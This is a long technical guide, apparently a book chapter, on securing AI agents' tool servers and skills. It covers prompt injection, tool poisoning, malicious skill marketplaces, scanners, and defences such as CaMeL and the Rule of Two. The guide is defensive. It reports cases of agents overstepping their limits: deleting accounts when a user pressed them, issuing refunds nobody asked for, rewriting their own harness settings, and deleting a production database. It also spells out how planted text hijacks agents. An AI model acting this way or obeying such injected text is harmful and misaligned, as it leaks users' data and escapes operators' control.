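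When a user claimed to have a manager's approval and pressed the agent to delete accounts, agents that could see all the tools carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 runs. With Skilder, they did so in none, because the session didn't allow the administrator role.

In another test, a user demanded a $1,200 refund from an agent with a $500 limit. No refund above $500 went through Skilder in 60 runs, but the agent tested the limit in only one of them by attempting a larger refund. In nine others, the agent issued a $500 refund that nobody had asked for, so the limit capped the loss but did not make the agent follow the procedure.

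Roles also add steps that some models handle badly. On ordinary support tasks, agents succeeded in 198 of 240 runs with Skilder and 229 of 240 with all tools visible. Most of the difference came from two of the cheaper models. Roles save tokens only when the catalogue is large. With 30 tools, the two designs used about the same number of tokens. With 225 tools, a simple lookup took about 9,000 tokens with roles and 51,000 without. The company that sells Skilder produced all these results by simulating its rules with made-up tool replies.

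Skilder has the same drawback as Cloudflare's `execute` tool. Every request reaches it as `call_tool`, so a company's other rules based on tool names no longer work.

### The dispute over starting local servers

To use a local MCP server, a harness has to start it by running a command given in the configuration. In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that this makes the protocol itself unsafe. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes a design flaw in Anthropic's official MCP libraries that lets an attacker run any command on affected systems.

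OX Security's researchers started with GPT Researcher, a program that let users add their own MCP servers through a web page. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that any command a user entered ran on the machine hosting the program, even if the command didn't start a working MCP server and the user saw an error. The researchers found similar problems elsewhere and ran commands on six live commercial services.

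Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour and not a valid vulnerability, because changing the configuration requires the user's explicit permission. It said developers are responsible for checking what goes into the configuration. OX Security answered that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger, so the libraries should protect them by running only commands from an approved list or a manifest.

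Anthropic's argument is sound for a person using a harness on their own laptop. They can already run any command, so a configuration file that runs one gives them no new authority. The argument fails when somebody else can write the configuration. A visitor to a website, for example, shouldn't be able to run commands on its server. OX Security also found that in the code editor Windsurf, injected text could make a command run without any action by the user. This happened in none of the other editors it tested, which suggests that approval prompts offered some protection there.

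OX Security's proposed fix would help, but less than the company implies. Upsonic, one of the products on its list of vulnerabilities, already had a list of approved commands, but an attacker could get around it by passing certain arguments to an approved program that installs and runs packages. The company's estimate of 200,000 vulnerable servers is an upper limit, and its figure of 150 million is a count of downloads, not of systems an attacker could reach.

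Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio servers but didn't change how the libraries start them. Under the protocol's policy, whoever runs a server is still responsible for isolating it. When OX Security published its list of ten vulnerabilities in affected products, developers had already fixed three, including one in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway to language models. According to Forkast, US government guidance in May and June 2026 also identified the stdio transport as a structural risk.

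A Model Context Protocol proposal would require harnesses that install local servers with one click to show the user the exact command, in full, before running it. Users could then spot an obviously wrong command, but they can't tell much about what an unfamiliar package's code does from its name. In a web product, such a prompt doesn't help, because the person approving the command may be the attacker. The product's developers should let users choose only from servers the developers have configured, and should run each server in a container without access to other customers' data.

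## Checking skills and tool servers written by others

Before an agent uses a stranger's skill or tool server, someone has to check what the package contains, and check again whenever it changes.

### What a stranger's package can contain

A skill's author controls its instructions, its scripts and its dependencies (the other packages the scripts install). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* warns against skimming the header of SKILL.md and studying only the instructions below it, because the header's contents enter every session's prompt and so have a wider reach. Instructions can also send the agent to a web page for further guidance, and the page's owner can rewrite it at any time.

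A tool server's author controls the tool definitions and the server's code. A user can inspect a local server's code, but the operator of a remote server can replace its code without changing anything on the user's machine.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* divides attacks through skills into seven categories, with 19 scenarios in all.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | A malicious skill has almost the same name as a popular one |
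| Consent abuse | A harmful update inherits the approval the user gave the original |
| Prompt injection | SKILL.md contains hostile instructions |
| Code execution | An image converter's script downloads ransomware |
| Data theft | The skill has the agent read SSH keys and send them away |
| Persistence | The skill adds instructions to a file the agent reads in every session |
| Spread between agents | The agent passes hostile instructions to other agents |

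Incidents involving skills have been documented in every category except the last. Persistence makes cleanup harder because deleting the skill doesn't delete what it wrote elsewhere. One malicious skill added a command to Claude Code's settings, and the command downloaded and ran the attacker's code at the start of each later session.

### Poisoned definitions and changed packages

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's definition. Invariant Labs, a security company, named the attack in 2025. *MCPTox* (2025) was an early benchmark that tested it on real MCP servers. Other benchmarks of the time put hostile text in a tool's output, which the agent receives only after calling the tool. A poisoned definition is already in the prompt when the model chooses its first call.

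A poisoned tool can cause harm even if the agent never runs it. In an example from *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a banking agent to transfer $5,000. The description of the agent's account backup tool contains an instruction to email the account details to an outside address before any transfer. The agent sends the details with its ordinary email tool, without ever running the backup tool.

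A server can also offer harmless tool definitions until the user approves it, then replace them with harmful ones, which security researchers call a rug pull. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the whole public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions, and 4.2% had a remote address on a different host under the same registry name. Most of these changes are probably ordinary maintenance. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether a server has changed them.

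Pinning a version means installing exactly the release that somebody reviewed, ideally after checking that its hash, a fingerprint computed from the files, matches. A malicious update then can't reach the agent until someone accepts it. Skills lack this protection by default because the user's approval applies to the skill's name, not its contents.

A pin doesn't prevent changes to text that the package fetches while it runs. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security got a skill accepted into an open-source collection and advertised it on Instagram. The skill directed agents to a documentation page that the researchers controlled, and they added hostile instructions to the page only after the skill had passed review. They gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner they tried had cleared the skill, and its hash never changed. Air Security also found that 17,822 of 142,836 published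 skills relied on outside instructions that somebody could change in this way.

Pinning a package version can also preserve old flaws. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills that depended on a package version with a known flaw. In 78.3% of them, at least one of the flaws was already public when the author published the skill. Anyone who pins a package therefore has to keep checking whether the pinned version is safe.

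### Flagged, flawed and malicious

Headlines about unsafe packages often lump together three different findings. A flagged pattern is something a scanner matched, and it may be harmless. An accidental weakness is a flaw the author left in by mistake. Confirmed malice is deliberate harm that someone has verified.

The widely quoted figure that 26.1% of skills are vulnerable is based on flagged patterns. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared, leaving 31,132. A rule-based scanner and filters for hostile text picked out 12,847 candidates, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged each. The final count was 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of the 31,132.

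They also labelled 200 skills by hand to test the method. It found 82.5% of the skills that the reviewers considered vulnerable, and it was right about 86.7% of the skills it flagged. But "vulnerable" covers malware, careless code and risky habits such as leaving a dependency unpinned, and the method can't reliably distinguish them. It flagged some legitimate security-testing tools because they have to do dangerous things.

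According to the same study, 5.2% of skills had severe patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent. A follow-up, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), confirmed only 157 of 98,380 skills as malicious, or 0.16%. The team collected the skills from the same marketplaces in January 2026 and selected 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each of these in a container with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic and file access. During these runs, 762 skills did something suspicious, and two researchers examined each of them by hand.

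One attacker, who imitated well-known brands, wrote over half of the 157 skills, and the marketplaces removed them all. The true number is probably higher, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and the researchers never ran skills that matched no suspicious pattern. Still, *MalSkills* (2026) reports a similar share. Its scanner flagged 620 skills in a collection of about 150,000, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them, about 0.27% of the collection.

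Li, Guo and colleagues looked only for accidental weaknesses in all 48,682 skills on the marketplace ClawHub in March 2026. Their tools flagged 848 skills in which text supplied by the agent might run as a command or code. Reviewers confirmed the flaw in 315, or 0.6% of the marketplace. One was a travel skill that pasted the destination city into a shell command, so an attacker could hide a command in place of the city in a travel-approval email.

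Vulnerable dependencies were more common but mattered less. The researchers found 1,555 skills that used a package version with a known flaw, about half of the skills whose package versions they could determine. The agent's input could reach the flawed code in only 47 of them. When the researchers tried a sample of attacks in a sandbox, 21 of the 22 attacks on flaws in the skills' own code worked, and none of the 14 on flaws in dependencies did. A reviewer with limited time should therefore read the skill's own scripts before working through dependency warnings.

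They also gave an agent running on GPT-4o-mini 200 of the flagged skills, along with outside content that contained a hostile command. The command ran with 97 of the skills, but in nearly every case the agent's own shell ran it before the skill started, and 56 of the 97 skills had no confirmed flaw. When they repeated the 97 attacks, 92 worked with the shell and only 10 worked with a tool that passed the arguments straight to the program. Replacing the shell with such a tool is a change to make in the harness, and checking the skills would not have revealed the need for it.

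The best-known measurement of MCP servers covers 1,899 open-source servers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) calls it the first large-scale study of its kind and says it used static analysis, which examines code without running it. The study found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. These findings are also flagged patterns and don't show that anyone had attacked a user.

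Kraishan checked 294 of a scanner's flags by hand, and 56% were real. The share ranged from 93% for unpinned dependencies to 17% for command injection. The scanner had reported at least one severe weakness in 11.1% of the 14,353 servers whose code was available, and correcting for false flags lowers that to about 7.6%. The hand-checked sample included no tool-poisoning flags, so it doesn't show how many of those are false.

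Checks of remote servers also go out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers live on the internet and found that 91.8% had no OAuth login. About three days later, 41.6% of the confirmed servers had disappeared.

### The ClawHub campaign

ClawHub is the main skill marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. Koi Security began auditing it in late January 2026 and disclosed a coordinated malware campaign on 1 February. By 5 February, the Chinese security team Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, SSH keys, API keys and cryptocurrency wallets from Mac and Windows machines.

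The campaign required few resources. ClawHub accepted skills from any account more than a week old, without proof of identity. The attackers gave their skills names that resembled those of popular ones, then inflated their download counts and ratings. One malicious skill reached the top of its category.

Estimates of the campaign's size vary. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites Cisco's figure of over 800 malicious skills, or roughly 20% of the ClawHub registry, which implies a total of about 4,000 skills. ClawHub had more than ten times as many by the March snapshot, so the 20% can only describe the registry's early weeks.

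Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub for *MalSkillBench*, recovering some deleted ones from old versions of the files. In total, 86.3% of the skills listed as a prerequisite another program that the user or agent had to install, and that program was typically the malware. Two accounts had published 81% of the collection.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* doesn't record how ClawHub responded to the campaign. ClawHub was screening skills by the time Guo and colleagues assembled their benchmark, but screening has not kept malicious skills out of marketplaces. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had protections.

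Fast removal doesn't solve the problem either. In July 2026, a malicious skill on another marketplace, skills.sh, was installed more than 1.7 million times. The hosting platforms took it down within twelve hours of a warning from Zenity Labs, but copies survived on other sites and on users' machines. The skill format has no way to recall installed copies, so an organisation needs its own record of which skills it has installed and where.

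### How well scanners work

MalSkillBench tests scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular, presumably harmless ones from ClawHub. Guo and colleagues generated most of the malicious skills with a language model, using real malware and prompt injections as examples, and kept those that passed a check in a sandbox. The table shows six of the twelve configurations they tested.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
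|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Scanners that use a language model can judge whether an action fits the skill's stated purpose. They catch more attacks, but they also flag harmless skills that install a helper program or ask for a token. Most scanners do worse when the attack is entirely in the instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99% of attacks in code and 75% of those in instructions.

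The ranking changes if the test includes only the 703 skills that real attackers published. VirusTotal then catches 87.9% of them, because most install malware that it detects. It catches only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials directly, so its score would probably fall if attackers switched methods.

Even Sentry's scanner, which had the highest detection rate, would produce mostly false alarms on a real marketplace, because very few published skills are malicious, compared with half of those in the benchmark. If 160 of every 100,000 skills are malicious, as the count by Liu, Chen and colleagues suggests, the scanner would catch about 157 of them and flag about 23,400 harmless skills, so roughly one alert in 150 would be real. The rate of false alarms may differ for less popular skills, because the harmless skills in the benchmark were the marketplace's most downloaded.

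Newer scanners seem to do better. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) tested their scanner on 1,000 skills from MalSkillBench. Their results imply that it caught about 91% of the malicious skills and flagged about 1% of the harmless ones, but on a different benchmark it flagged 7% of harmless skills. They also scanned 1,587 skills from 75 of the most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills. Analysts confirmed 53 of the 59 problems the scanner reported, most of them exploitable mistakes in skills with a legitimate purpose.

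A company that can't send private code to an outside service can run a scanner on a small local model. Ou and colleagues' scanner uses fixed rules to collect suspicious passages, then the model checks them against the skill's purpose. It took under 30 seconds per skill. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.905 out of 1 on MalSkillBench but 0.807 on a benchmark of malicious skills from real marketplaces.

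### Skills that are harmful only together

Some skills are safe alone but dangerous in combination. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, a backup skill copies the user's SSH keys into an archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public site when it prepares a support request. A hostile web page could lead the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill, which would publish the keys even though neither skill had been changed.

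*CompoSkill* (2026) demonstrates a similar attack. While checking a software release, an agent came across injected instructions to collect the latest configuration, compile it into an audit report and send the report to outside auditors. The agent used a different skill for each step, and a scanner had rated all three skills safe. Against one agent, such attacks usually worked best with three skills, because each extra step was another chance to fail.

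Checking combinations of skills is too much work for a person. Fifty installed skills form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner maps which files, settings and commands the skills share, and looks for routes by which private data could leave or untrusted text could reach a sensitive operation. On a benchmark of 1,325 sets of skills, it found 99.6% of the dangerous ones, and 98.7% of its warnings were correct.

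Among the 1,587 popular skills, it found only two dangerous combinations. One paired a skill that retrieves old conversations with one that posts messages on Slack. Such combinations may be rare among popular skills, but a company's own set could well contain one, because many useful workflows read private data and send something out.

### Planning without the poisoned definition

Scanning definitions for suspicious text will miss some poisoned ones and block some legitimate ones, such as the definition of a bank's transfer tool that requires an identity check first. Shi, Wang and colleagues propose a defence that works while the agent plans.

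They tested poisoned definitions on an agent running GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work. They added hostile instructions to the descriptions of about 40% of the tools, choosing rarely used ones, to make the agent take actions such as sending money to an attacker. Five existing defences, including a prompt to ignore stray instructions and a filter that removed tools unsuited to the task, reduced the attacks' success rate but left it fairly high. The agent still completed most of its tasks, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong.

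Their defence, Tool-Guard, uses isolated planning. It keeps the tools in two groups and never puts definitions from both groups in the model's context at once. Every tool starts in the main group. Before a call runs, Tool-Guard checks whether the call serves the user's request and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results.

In the banking example, the email fails this check because the user never asked for one. Tool-Guard moves the email tool into the second group and has the model plan again separately for each group, using only that group's definitions. When the model plans with the email tool, it no longer sees the backup tool's poisoned description, so nothing prompts it to send the email. The email tool is still available if the task needs it later.

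Tool-Guard reduced the attacks' success to a negligible level, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The agent used about 1.5 times as many tokens as one with no defence. The results also held for attacks designed to evade Tool-Guard. But a poisoned definition might still succeed if it changed only a detail of something the user had requested. Tool-Guard doesn't protect against a server with accurate definitions and malicious code.

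GPT-4o dates from 2024 and MCPTox from August 2025, so neither test shows how often tool poisoning works on the models that agents use in late 2026. Newer models may resist it better, but a designer shouldn't rely on that without testing the model.

### A checking procedure

The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort. A package that passes them all can still be harmful, so it should run in a sandbox with narrow credentials.

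1. Find out who publishes the package. A person has to do this, starting from the website of the service it connects to and not from a marketplace search. Popularity is a poor guide. *SkillProbe* (2026) found potential risks as often in the 100 leading skills as in little-known ones, and Kraishan found only a weak link between a server's GitHub stars and its safety. This step won't reveal that someone has taken over an honest publisher's account.

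2. List everything the package contains or fetches. A program can list the scripts, dependencies, installation commands, web addresses and tool definitions. It can't predict what an outside page will contain tomorrow, so a person should remove such links or replace them with saved copies.

3. Run a scanner, preferably one that reads the instructions and the code together. An alert is a reason to look more closely, and a clean result doesn't prove that the package is safe. Scanners are likely to miss attacks written as plausible instructions, as well as anything that arrives after the scan.

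4. Read the header, the instructions, the tool definitions and the package's own scripts. A person should ask whether the stated purpose requires each action, especially installing another program, reading credentials or contacting an outside address. A language model can summarise long scripts, but hostile text in them may mislead it. The reader can't inspect a remote server's code and will rarely have time to read every dependency.

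5. Run the package in a sandbox with fake credentials while a program records the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. A person then compares the record with the package's purpose. Code that waits for a certain date or a real customer's data will look harmless.

6. Check the package together with those already installed. A program can trace shared files and settings, and a person has to decide whether a route from private data to an outside address is intended. This can miss data that passes between skills only through the agent's conversation.

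7. Pin the exact versions and save the hashes and tool definitions. A program can compare them with the current ones before each session and block anything that has changed until a person reviews it. It should also look up the pinned dependencies regularly in a database of known flaws. None of this will detect new code on a remote server whose definitions stay the same.

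## Limiting harm when tools bring in hostile text

A tool server can pass all these checks and still bring hostile text to the agent. A GitHub server with no malicious code returns whatever strangers have written in bug reports, and reviewing the server's code won't reveal what they will write. The designer therefore has to work out what a misled agent could do with all its tools together.

### Three tools that are safe apart

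Earlier, a stranger's bug report led an agent to publish a private file. The agent needed three tools to do this:

```
read_issue          →  read_file            →  post_comment
brings in text         brings in private       sends text out
from strangers         company data            to the public
```

Each tool has an ordinary use, and removing any one of them breaks the path.

| Tool removed | What a hostile bug report can still achieve |
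|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Nothing, because it never reaches the agent |
| `read_file` | A nonsense comment with no private data in it |
| `post_comment` | A misleading answer to the user, but nothing leaves the company |

Security researchers often use the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to send data out. Simon Willison points out that the danger arises whenever a model with tools can read untrusted text, whether or not it uses MCP.

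Removing a tool helps only if no remaining tool can do the same job. A shell with network access can read private data, bring in hostile text and send data out. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes tests in which instructions hidden in a project's README made agents send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases.

A single tool server can also have all the capabilities needed for hostile text to cause a data leak. Noma Security reviewed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. Half of the servers that could communicate externally could also take in untrusted text and read sensitive data, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*.

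Data may leak through a channel that doesn't look like a tool for sending messages. In an attack called ForcedLeak, text that a stranger entered in a web form led Salesforce's agent to look up sensitive records and put them into the address of an image. The address pointed to a domain that was still on Salesforce's allowlist.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe attacks in which a single hostile tool hijacks an agent's normal workflow, then collects or corrupts the private data in it.

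### A Git server beside a file server

Anthropic's official Git server lets an agent run common Git operations, and the user can restrict it to one repository at startup. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three missing checks. The server did not check that the repository named in a call was the permitted one. Its `git_init` tool could turn any folder into a repository. Its `git_diff` tool passed its argument unchecked to the Git program, which could interpret it as an option that overwrites a file.

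An attacker only had to get the agent to read hostile text, for example in a README. With the Git server alone, a misled agent could delete files or load private ones into its context window. If the agent also had a tool for writing files, such as Anthropic's file server, it could run any code on the machine. Neither server offered a tool for running commands, but the file server could write Git's settings, which can name commands for Git to run.

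Anthropic marked Cyata's first report in June 2025 as merely informative. It reopened the case in July, after a second report showed that the agent could overwrite files and run code. Someone who reviewed only the Git server would also have missed the worst outcome.

The fixes add the missing checks. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) reports that the server now rejects arguments that look like options, and its *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) describes a check that each path lies inside the permitted repository. Anthropic also removed `git_init` because the server is meant for existing repositories, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025). Cyata advises users to install version 2025.12.18 or later.

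These fixes don't separate the two servers. If the file server can write inside the permitted repository, it may still be able to change the repository's Git settings, so an operator should block the server from the `.git` folder.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents read project instructions from a file in the folder where they start, such as `AGENTS.md` for Codex or `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or permission, and operating systems don't treat a text file as a program that needs approval. An attacker can therefore put a file in Downloads that an agent started there could read as its user's instructions.

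In October 2026, Forever Security reported finding such a file on a customer's computer. The file looked like a long set of engineering guidelines, and the company's software stopped the agent as it tried to install a malicious package, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Nobody knew how the file had got there. BleepingComputer confirmed that a demonstration of the silent download worked with a harmless file, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier dans vos*.

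When Forever Security's researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders also ran the attacker's command.

Claude Code was harder to fool, but when the researchers wrote a different file asking it to send its model requests through a server they controlled, it complied about half the time. Those requests contained the user's login token, which the researchers could use to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code within the same session.

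Help Net Security doesn't give the sandbox settings for these tests. By default, Codex's sandbox blocks network access and file writes outside the workspace, so the 90% figure may not apply to a default installation.

About half of Forever Security's customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder. The company advises people not to start agents there, to read any instruction file they didn't write, and to check the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers. Anyone who finds a planted file should also replace their login token.

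The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. But a harness could be designed differently, to require the user's approval before first loading an instruction file and to block the agent from changing the harness's own settings.

### User comments that arrive through WebMCP

Suppose a shop uses WebMCP to offer visiting agents a tool that returns product reviews. If a reviewer has hidden an instruction in a review, the shop's tool delivers it to an agent working in a customer's logged-in browser. Chrome for Developers (2026) calls this a contaminated output. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) listed the risk earlier. Both sources warn of the risk but report no incidents or attack success rates.

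Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that websites add `untrustedContentHint` to any tool that returns text from users. The agent's developer should then have the model treat that output as data and limit which other sites the agent can use during the task. If the agent can read reviews but can't contact an unrelated site, there are fewer ways for a hostile review to make it send out the customer's data.

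Search Engine Journal's *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents Can Be Used To Hijack* argues that labelling the output is the website's job, and that it will often fall to marketing staff who don't read threat models. The article recommends two other settings for a review tool, but neither deals with the hostile review. `exposedTo` controls which other sites can use the tool. `readOnlyHint` marks the tool as changing nothing, which makes the agent less likely to ask the user before calling it. The agent is exposed to the attack when it reads the reviews, and the harm comes in a later call.

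The label can also fail because a malicious site won't apply it, or because the model follows the labeled instruction anyway.

### Who has to check a handle

Some security writers expect more checks to be missing after the July 2026 revision of MCP. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri argue that the revision moves security duties from the protocol to developers. They work for Akamai, which sells protection against such attacks.

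A handle is an identifier, such as a basket ID, that one tool returns and the model passes to the next. The old session identifier travelled in an HTTP header, which the model never read (Pik, 2026, *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*). A handle appears in the conversation, so it can end up in a support ticket or a shared transcript. According to Kale (2026, *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*), a handle that an attacker plants or reads through prompt injection is a valid credential.

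That holds only if the server accepts a handle from anyone. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. On a server with logins, a stranger who copies Maria's handle must still present an access token, and that token identifies the stranger.

The old sessions also helped developers less than the argument implies. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, explains that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one session for as long as they were open. Developers therefore couldn't know whether a session covered one call or a day's conversations. Popular servers were already passing pull-request numbers and customer identifiers through the model, and those need the same ownership check as a basket. Zavodchik and colleagues themselves list session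 hijacking among the risks that the revision removes.

But the critics have a point about the wording, because the protocol requires servers to verify requests but only recommends tying each handle to the user who created it. A developer could check that a customer is logged in, forget to check whose basket the handle refers to, and arguably still comply with the protocol.

When a handle arrives, a server with logins should do the following:

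```
user = verify(access_token)
basket = find(owner=user.id, handle=basket_id)
if basket is None:
    refuse()
if basket.expired:
    return "This basket has expired. Create a new one."
if not user.may("add_item", basket):
    refuse()
```

The user's identity has to come from the verified token, because the model or an attacker could have filled in any other field. The last check matters when someone's permissions have changed since they created the basket.

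For servers without logins, Alexander advises generating each handle from at least 128 random bits.

Alexander also presents handles as a way to share work with a colleague, but a server that follows the recommendation to accept a handle only from its owner will reject the colleague's request. To allow sharing, the server needs a list of the people who may use each basket.

None of these checks stops an agent from misusing its own user's handle. If Maria has a test order and a real one, hostile text might lead her agent to cancel the real one, and the token, owner and expiry date would all be correct. Kale's remedy of validating the handle on each request, without relying on defences in the conversation, would miss this attack. Pik asks for both validation and defences in the conversation.

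### Separating the plan from the data

Defences applied within the conversation are often weak. For WebMCP, Chrome suggests putting untrusted text between markers, a technique called spotlighting, and scanning it with a filter such as Google's Model Armor. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting and Model Armor. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

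*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich that doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the release notes to whoever filed bug report 212.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, but no tool results. It writes a program:

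```
issue = github.get_issue("shop", 212)
address = extract(issue, "the reporter's email address")
notes = files.read("release-notes.md")
send_email(to=address, body=notes)
```

2. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps the bug report in a variable. The planning model never reads the report, so hostile text in it can't add a step to the plan.

3. A second model, which has no tools, carries out `extract`. Hostile text can still mislead it into returning the wrong address.

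4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Here it knows that the address came from text anyone could have written, and that the notes came from a company file.

5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter applies a policy. If the notes are public, it sends them. If they are confidential, it blocks the call or asks the user.

A fixed plan doesn't protect the arguments, so without steps 4 and 5 an attacker could have the intended document sent to the wrong person.

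In the June 2025 revision of the CaMeL paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Tool-Guard has a smaller effect on both task completion and token use, but it relies on a model to judge each call and so offers no guarantee. These results come from 2025 models, and newer models may lose less performance under these defenses.

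Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user says "do everything on the to-do list in this email", the planning model can't write the program without reading the email. Hostile text can also still make a summary false, and the guarantee depends on someone writing a sound policy for every tool. A program can also leak private data through its behaviour, for example by making as many web requests as the value of a secret number, which is another example of Lampson's covert channel.

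*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible design called Fides. Fides also labels each value by trustworthiness and confidentiality, but it lets the planner read untrusted text when a task requires it. After that, it treats the planner's decisions as untrusted, and a policy can block consequential calls. The agent can still read the to-do list, but it may need the user's approval to act on it. Costa and colleagues report that Fides completes a broad range of AgentDojo tasks with its guarantees in force.

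### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler approach that needs no special interpreter. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the operator needs some other reliable way to validate them.

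The bug-report agent's work could be split into two sessions. One would read strangers' reports and post replies, using a token that covers only the public project. The other would read and change the private repository without reading any reports. But if the first session writes a summary for the second, the summary can carry a stranger's instruction, so it is also untrusted input.

GitHub uses a related split in its agentic workflows. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, the agent's MCP server can only read, and a separate job with its own permissions carries out the writes. This protects little if the separate job carries out every write the agent requests, so it needs its own limits on what it can write.

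Meta presents the rule as design guidance and gives no measured success rate. The nearest evidence is Rai's small pilot, in which limiting the agent to a few preselected tools stopped every attack. If half of the servers that communicate externally have all three properties, as in Noma's review, an operator who follows the rule would have to supervise those servers, split them up or switch off some of their tools.

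Two properties can be enough for serious harm. The flawed Git server could overwrite a user's files on a stranger's instructions without reading anything private. An agent can also cause damage without hostile input, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. The rule is most useful against data theft, so the agent still needs narrow permissions and backups.

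### What a harness can check in each form

With typed tool calls, the harness or server can check the name and arguments of every call. A check on the path would have stopped the Git server from accessing paths outside its repository. It wouldn't have stopped the bug-report leak, because the agent was permitted to read the private file and to post a comment. To stop that leak, the harness would have had to detect that a stranger's text had prompted the first call and that the second contained private data.

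Even with typed calls, the harness can't determine which tool results influenced the model's next words, because the results enter the context window together. The cautious assumption is that once the model has read hostile text, every later call may serve the attacker. A harness can then apply a simple rule, such as requiring approval for outgoing messages for the rest of the session.

Generated code is harder to check line by line but can make the flow of data easier to follow. In CaMeL's program, the address passes from one variable to another, and the interpreter can record its origin at each step. This works because CaMeL allows only a restricted form of Python and runs it in its own interpreter. Most code-execution interfaces run ordinary code in a sandbox, which controls what the program can reach but doesn't record where each value came from.

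Shell commands are the hardest to track because they pass data through files and other programs, and a harness can't reliably follow it by reading the command text. The practical defence is to keep credentials out of reach and restrict the network so that stolen data can't be sent out. These restrictions have to cover the harness as well as the shell. In the attack on Claude Code, the agent edited a settings file to change the address the harness used to connect to its model, and the harness then sent the login token to the new address.

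### Whether a skill's influence is harder to observe

A skill has no calls of its own, which Noma Security argues makes it harder to monitor than an MCP tool. A defender can log the arguments and response of each tool call. For a skill, the log shows only when the agent loaded it and what the agent did later. If the agent deletes a file, the defender can only guess which instruction led to it.

Noma is right that the link is hard to prove in a single incident, but this is also true of text from tool servers. In the banking example, the log would have contained an ordinary call to the email tool, but no evidence that another tool's poisoned description had prompted it. A harness can record calls exactly, but it is hard to prove which text influenced them, whether that text came from a skill, a tool definition or a bug report.

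Operators can also measure a skill's influence by running the same requests with and without it, as Zhang and colleagues did. This shows the effect across many runs, though it can't explain one past action with certainty. Operators can run this test after an incident only if the harness saved the exact text of every skill and tool definition in the prompt.

Noma adds that skills are less vulnerable to harmful updates than MCP servers, because a skill is usually a static file, while many servers fetch their newest version each time they start. This is true only of skills that contain all their own instructions, and Air Security's skill did not.

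## A worked case: an agent that issues refunds

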